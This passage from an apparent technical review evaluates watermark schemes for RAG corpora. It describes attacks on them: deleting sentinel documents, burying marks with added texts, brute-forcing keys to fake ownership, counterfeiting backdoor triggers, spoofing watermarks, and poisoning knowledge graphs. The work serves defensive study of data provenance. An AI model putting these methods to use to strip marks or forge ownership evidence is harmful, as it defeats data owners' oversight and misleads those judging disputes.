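The proof is correct, but the distances Kwok and colleagues put into it don't all match their own results. They give the distance for the entity graph on MS MARCO as 0.082, but the entity-graph rule deleted 76% of the sentinels there and only 7.9% of the genuine documents, a gap of 0.68. The distance can't be smaller than the gap, so the guaranteed loss is at most 0.92 − 0.68, or 24%. The published 31.4% is therefore not the lowest limit across the features they tested.

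They also give no distance for retrieval frequency. On FiQA, deleting every document that never reached the top 50 removed 72% of the sentinels and 21.4% of the genuine documents, so the distance is at least 0.51. Combining features can't reduce the distance. For example, an operator could also look for names that appear in only one document and nowhere on the web. Real products usually appear in several of a company's documents, but a sentinel's name may not.

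The limit assumes that the operator doesn't have the owner's secrets. An operator with the secret key and the pool of invented facts could work out which 50 the owner chose and delete only those. If the owner gives each customer a different set of sentinels, two customers could get a similar result by comparing their copies and deleting every document that appears in only one. Giving no two customers the same sentinel helps the owner identify who leaked the corpus, but it would also make this attack more complete.

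Finally, the limit counts only deleted documents, so it doesn't cover attacks made when the system answers a question. An operator could also combine deletion with such an attack. On MS MARCO, the entity-graph rule left 12 sentinels, and paraphrasing reduced the match rate to 52%. If paraphrasing affects the surviving sentinels as it does the rest, the owner would get about six matches on average, and fewer than five about 16% of the time. Kwok and colleagues didn't test such combinations.

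### Refusing what the system can't confirm

An operator can keep every document and instruct the generator not to repeat doubtful facts. A moderate prompt to filter out unverified information had almost no effect on SentinelRAG. A stricter prompt included a warning about watermarks and instructions to check each fact against the generator's own knowledge and to refuse when the check failed.

Kwok and colleagues also gave the system a web search tool and tested two policies. The system could either use the web to add to its answers or check them, or it had to ignore anything in the corpus that it couldn't confirm on the web. The table gives the share of ordinary questions that the system refused and the number of sentinels, out of 50, that the owner could still detect.

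| Policy | NFCorpus | FiQA | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt | 23% / 42 | 11% / 44 | 14% / 31 | 63% / 33 |
| Web search allowed | 12% / 48 | 18% / 47 | 20% / 28 | 34% / 36 |
| Web confirmation required | 52% / 7 | 50% / 15 | 42% / 11 | 72% / 0 |

Requiring confirmation removed the mark completely on HotpotQA, but the system then refused 72% of ordinary questions. On the other three corpora, it refused about half the questions and the owner could still detect the mark.

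Kwok and colleagues attribute the refusals to the system's inability to tell private facts from invented ones, since private facts are often missing from the public web. This makes sense for a manufacturer's internal repair records. It is a poor explanation for HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several Wikipedia articles that the system may have failed to find or connect. A better search agent might confirm more of the genuine facts in public material without confirming any sentinels, which would reduce the refusals. The system would still refuse many questions about a truly private corpus.

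### Adding documents to bury the mark

The operator can add documents instead of removing them, so that the new ones compete with the marks for a place in the search results. Lv and colleagues made such documents by joining random pairs of texts from the corpus, and added up to 2,500 of them.

The results seem to conflict with a figure in the October 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues. Lv and colleagues report that RAG-WM kept 100% verification success after this attack, but the survey gives a drop in RAG-WM's "watermark integrity" from 100% to 46.67% after knowledge was added.

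The two figures measure different things. The lower one is the share of test questions that still retrieved a marked text, or 14 out of 30. It comes from NFCorpus with 2,500 added texts and a system that retrieves one passage per question. The number of answers containing the planted claim fell from 24 to 13, still well above the three needed to detect the theft.

"Integrity" is also the wrong label, because Lv and colleagues use that word to mean not accusing innocent systems. The survey makes a similar mistake when it repeats the description by Ward's designers of missed detections as false positives.

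Whether 13 matches are enough depends on the chance rate. At the 1% Lv and colleagues assume, the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸. At the 30% Kwok and colleagues assume, it is about 0.08, too high to count as a detection. At 7%, the highest rate they measured for RAG-WM on NFCorpus, it is below one in ten million. The mark therefore seems to have survived, but by a much smaller margin than "100%" suggests.

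The 2,500 texts amount to about 70% of NFCorpus, and Lv and colleagues don't report how the texts affected ordinary answers. The attack was weaker when the system retrieved five passages per question, as many real systems do. With five passages, matches on NFCorpus fell only from 27 to 17.

Retrieving more passages doesn't hide the marks either. When Lv and colleagues retrieved up to 50 passages per question, the owner still got at least 19 matches out of 30. SentinelRAG's match rate on NFCorpus was 88% with a single passage and stayed high with up to 50. Changing the retriever didn't help the operator, even when Kwok and colleagues switched to the word-matching method BM25.

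### Who chose the attacks

Of the 118 papers in the October 2026 survey, 108 report that their method improves protection, nine report mixed results, and one reports that protection got worse. Liu and colleagues don't conclude from this that the problem is nearly solved, because designers almost always test their defences against attacks they implemented themselves. Only 48 papers received a low-concern rating for testing against adaptive attackers, and just 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adjust each one to the previous answers. On a separate rating, 72 raised high concern because they gave results without any measure of uncertainty.

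Kwok and colleagues tried more attacks than most, but they chose the attack settings themselves. On FiQA, raising the embedding-distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the loss of genuine documents from 36.7% to 0.03% and increased the number of surviving sentinels from 3 to 49. They tested no thresholds in between. A real attacker would search that range for a setting that leaves four sentinels while losing the fewest genuine documents.

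Kwok and colleagues tested rival methods, so their results deserve more weight when they favor a rival. They found that RAG-WM survives paraphrasing, keeping at least 44 of its 50 matches on every corpus. Their finding that paraphrasing breaks Ward and the canaries deserves less weight, because they had a reason to find it and tested Ward from a weak starting point.

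## How much does a positive test prove, and can it be forged?

Even if a watermark survives every removal attack, its owner can still accuse the wrong company. This can happen when the owner underestimates how often systems that never used the marked data test positive by chance.

### The same matches at different chance rates

Suppose an owner asks 50 questions and gets 11 matches. If innocent systems match 2% of the time, they average one match, and the probability of 11 or more is about 4 in a billion. If they match 30% of the time, they average 15, and the probability of 11 or more is 92%. How much the 11 matches prove therefore depends on how often innocent systems match. To keep the probability of flagging an innocent system below 0.01, the owner needs at least five matches if that rate is 2% and at least 24 if it is 30%.

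Kwok and colleagues base these two rates for SentinelRAG and RAG-WM on their tests of unmarked systems. SentinelRAG's questions matched at most 1% of the time, while RAG-WM's rate reached 12% on MS MARCO and 29% on FiQA. The table shows how RAG-WM's rate on FiQA varied with the generator, and how strong the evidence from 11 matches in 50 would be at each rate.

| Generator | Matches on an unmarked system | p-value for 11 matches in 50 |
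|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.5% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Qwen-3-8B | 11.5% | 0.025 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.5% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.0% | 0.90 |

An owner with black-box access usually doesn't know which generator a suspect uses, so they can't tell which row applies.

Lv and colleagues found no matches on unmarked systems, but they didn't test FiQA, and the two teams' results nearly agree on HotpotQA. Lv and colleagues' older generators may explain some of the remaining gap. Their assumed chance rate of 1% is also doubtful, because RAG-WM keeps the most frequent relations in the corpus, and a language model is most likely to guess those. For example, a model asked how a pump and a seal kit are related may well guess that the pump includes the seal kit.

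SentinelRAG assumes that innocent systems match 2% of the time, but its two matches in 200 answers are also consistent with a true rate of about 3%. At that rate, five matches in 50 have a p-value of 0.017, which is above the significance threshold. The difference hardly matters when 39 or more sentinels match, but it could matter after a thief has removed most of them. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, an owner needs about 150 answers from innocent systems with no matches.

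The language model that judges the answers also affects the rate. When Kwok and colleagues replaced their usual judge with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of matches on MS MARCO rose from 78% to 82%. The smaller judge may have accepted vaguer answers, and it could do the same with an innocent system. Owners should measure the chance rate with the judge they will use in the real test.

### Questions that match together

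Repeated questions about the same fact can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose an owner has only ten invented facts and asks about each in five different wordings. An innocent system that guesses one fact correctly will probably do so in all five wordings, which gives five matches. The formula assigns five matches in 50 a p-value of 0.003, but the real probability of at least one lucky guess is

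$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18$$

The test would flag nearly one innocent system in five. Asking one question per sentinel avoids this. But several of RAG-WM's claims can mention the same entity, so one coincidence about that entity could count more than once.

False positives add up when an owner tests many systems. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 systems, five of which use the corpus. At a threshold of 0.01, the owner can expect about ten false positives along with the five true ones, so two-thirds of the accusations would be wrong. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 fixes this and only raises SentinelRAG's requirement from five matches to eight.

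The owner could also screen every suspect with half of the sentinels, 25 questions, and use the other 25 only on suspects that test positive. If each stage requires four matches, an innocent system passes both about twice in a million tries, provided that matches in the two halves are independent.

### A second mark on the stolen corpus

In a piracy attack, a thief claims to own a stolen corpus by adding a second watermark and getting a positive ownership test with their own key. Lv and colleagues argue that Ward is vulnerable because a thief can rewrite documents watermarked by Ward again, using another model and key. The second rewrite would also weaken the first mark, so each side could end up with a copy that carries only its own mark.

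Lv and colleagues defend RAG-WM by comparing the copies each side can produce. They argue that a thief can add a second mark but can't remove the owner's planted claims, so the thief's copy contains both marks, while the owner still has a copy with only one. The copy with two marks must then be the later one. RAG-WM's marks survive paraphrasing, which supports this argument, but the argument would fail if a thief found a way to remove enough of the planted claims.

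The defence also assumes that the thief's key detects no mark in the owner's copy. A thief who chooses the key after the theft can defeat this assumption by trying many keys. At a chance rate of 1%, a random key has about a 0.3% chance of producing the three matches in 30 questions that RAG-WM requires, so the thief can expect to find a suitable key after about 300 tries, all of them on a private copy. At the 29% rate measured on FiQA, almost any key would work. The thief could then get a positive test for their own mark on the owner's copy without having added anything to it.

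Someone can beat a test with threshold α by trying about 1/α keys. Ward's threshold of 0.00003 would take roughly 33,000 keys, but a computer can test them quickly because each one only requires hashing and counting tokens. A p-value is valid only if the person presenting it fixed the key before seeing the data.

### Counterfeit marks

*Forging the Unforgeable* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how an accused party can make a counterfeit mark for an image dataset. To mark a dataset, its owner stamps a pattern, such as a small patch in one corner, on some of the pictures and gives them all the same label, say "cat". A classifier trained on the dataset learns to label any picture with the patch "cat". To test a suspect classifier, the owner compares its outputs for pictures with and without the patch.

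The accused party makes a different pattern with the same effect:

1. Find the stamped pictures in the published dataset by looking for unusual fine detail. On one collection, this was 90 to 100% accurate, depending on the kind of pattern.
2. Run those pictures through the accused classifier to learn which label they trigger.
3. Train a clean classifier on the remaining pictures.
4. Train a small network to produce a new pattern that triggers the label in the accused classifier but has no such effect on the clean one.

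In tests of six watermarking methods on two image collections and two classifier designs, the counterfeits triggered the label 87 to 100% of the time, compared with 81 to 100% for the originals. Because a counterfeit looks different from the original, the accused party can present it as their own mark and point to an equally good test result. But the counterfeit doesn't explain why the owner's pattern also works on the classifier, so there is still evidence that the classifier learned from marked data, even though the data's ownership is in doubt.

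These experiments show little about RAG systems directly, because many patterns can have the same effect on a classifier, while a question about a sentinel has one expected answer. The underlying argument still applies to RAG systems, since a test of a system's behaviour can't show whose secret came first.

A RAG operator can also counterfeit more easily, because they control the corpus. After an accusation, they can add invented documents of their own and show that the system answers questions about them. The owner's test may even help the operator, because a question about Xylophine-9 in the query log reveals the name. The operator could then look up the sentinel, claim to have invented it, and delete it. An owner would be wise to have an independent witness record the answers before accusing anyone.

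A secret key doesn't prevent forgery by itself. SentinelRAG's key only selects facts from a pool, so a thief can use any key if they present a pool containing just the 50 facts they need. RAG-WM's key only picks positions in a list of entities, so a thief can write the list afterwards and put the entities they need at those positions.

### Forging a mark in the wording

An attacker can also try spoofing, which means writing new text that the owner's detector accepts as marked. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two spoofing attacks on the red-green watermark, each in four settings with 100 forged texts per setting.

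The first attack, DE-MARK, queries the watermarked model and uses its token probabilities to work out which tokens the watermark favors, then favors the same tokens in its own text. The detector accepted 98 to 100% of the forgeries, and 47 to 64% also reached a minimum quality score from a judge model. The second attack, JSV, learns from samples of marked and ordinary text without querying the model during the attack. The detector accepted at most 1% of its forgeries.

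Someone trying to forge Ward's mark would be in much the same position as the JSV attacker, with marked documents but no access to the watermarked model. This is encouraging for owners, but the trial was small and didn't test Ward itself or a fixed green list like the one in the canaries, which is probably easier to work out.

Someone can frame an innocent operator without forging anything. Anyone who can add documents to the operator's corpus can upload the owner's genuine marked documents, and the retriever will return them when the owner asks the test questions. The test would then correctly detect the documents, even if the operator didn't know they were there.

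### A dated record of the mark

*Forging the Unforgeable* concludes that an owner needs evidence from outside the test, such as a timestamp that shows the mark existed before the dispute. For a RAG corpus, the owner could combine everything the test depends on and compute

$$C=H(\text{key}\,\|\,\text{fact pool}\,\|\,\text{marked texts}\,\|\,\text{questions}\,\|\,\text{threshold})$$

where H is a hash function and the double bars mean joining the items end to end. Before releasing the corpus, the owner lodges C with a timestamping service or on a public blockchain. Nobody can work out the key or the texts from C, but changing any of them would change the hash. In a dispute, the owner hands the items to an expert, who recomputes C and runs the test. A thief who chose a key or wrote sentinels after the theft would have a later date.

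The published procedures for Ward, RAG-WM and SentinelRAG don't require such a record. Li and colleagues report that dataset owners seldom make one, which they attribute to cost and complexity. One hash can cover any number of documents, so the cost should be modest for a corpus that rarely changes. An owner who adds marks every day would need a new record for each batch.

A dated record can still mislead, because a thief could lodge records for 300 keys and later reveal only the one that happened to work. A court would therefore need to see every record each side has lodged. An early date also proves possession rather than authorship, since someone who stole the corpus before the owner marked it could have the earliest record.

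### How the data got there

If the owner measured the chance rate properly and lodged the key in advance, a positive result is good evidence that marked data reached the system and affected its answers. With claim-based marks, the number of matches also roughly indicates how much of the corpus the system has. When Kwok and colleagues gave a system half of each corpus, between 23 and 28 of the 50 sentinels matched.

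A positive test doesn't show who copied the data. The operator may have stolen it, bought it from a reseller who had no right to sell it, or received it from a contributor. If the system can search the web, it may have found a published document there without storing it.

The generator could also have learned the marked text in training. In that case, the company that trained the model copied the data, and the RAG operator may never have had it. The invented articles that Jovanović and colleagues used ruled this out, but a generator may well have trained on marked documents that have been on the web for a year. Asking the generator the same questions without any documents would help the owner check, but only if the owner knows which model it is and can access it.

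The test also cannot show whether the operator had permission. A licence might allow an operator to index documents for search but not to generate answers from them, or it might have expired while the documents stayed in the index. The answers could look the same as they would under a valid licence, so the owner would need the contracts and the operator's records to tell whether the use was permitted.

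### Use without copied wording

Copyright generally protects the wording of a text rather than the facts in it, so an owner may also need to know whether protected wording reached users. In an experiment for their survey, Liu and colleagues found that a system prevented from copying text can still reveal its content.

One experiment used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with three questions about hidden facts in each. A filter removed any run of eight tokens from an answer if the same run appeared in a protected document. Under ordinary retrieval, the models copied passages of 20 tokens in 64 to 89% of cases without the filter and in none with it. But an attacker who asked three questions, adjusting each one to the previous replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, compared with 3.3% after a single question. The three replies also let the attacker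 identify the exact source document 42.5% of the time.

A system with this filter would probably still give positive results for SentinelRAG, because the expected answers are often only a few words long. The owner would have evidence that the system used the corpus but none that it reproduced protected text. Ward depends on copied wording, but only in short runs, and many short matches don't show that the system copied a passage. To prove copying, an owner has to compare the answers directly with the protected text.

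### Theft that stays private

All these tests need answers from the suspect system. In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue that watermarks can't detect a thief who uses stolen data only in private, because the owner never sees the output. Their example is a drug company whose knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, ends up in a competitor's internal research system. Peizhuo Lv also led the work on RAG-WM.

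Their alternative, AURA, makes the stolen data useless instead of traceable. It adds plausible false entries throughout the graph, along with encrypted tags that identify them. The owner's system uses a key to read the tags and removes the false entries before they reach the generator. A thief without the key gets the true and false entries together. For example, if the graph records that a pump's warranty lasts two years, AURA might add an entry giving ten years.

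AURA first finds the smallest set of items that touches every link in the graph, so that a limited number of false entries can affect every relationship. It then generates candidate false entries and keeps those that change a language model's answers the most. In tests on four datasets, systems using the stolen graph answered at most 5.3% of questions correctly. The owner's system performed as well as before, with delays at most 14% longer. Even after advanced attempts to clean the stolen graph, accuracy was only 17.7%.

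AURA's protection depends entirely on the key. Wang and colleagues assume that the thief doesn't have it, but they also list malicious insiders among the likely thieves. An insider who can copy the graph might be able to copy the key too. A faulty filter would also expose the owner's users to far more false information than 50 sentinels would. AURA can't protect documents that the owner publishes for people to read, because readers have no key to remove the false entries.
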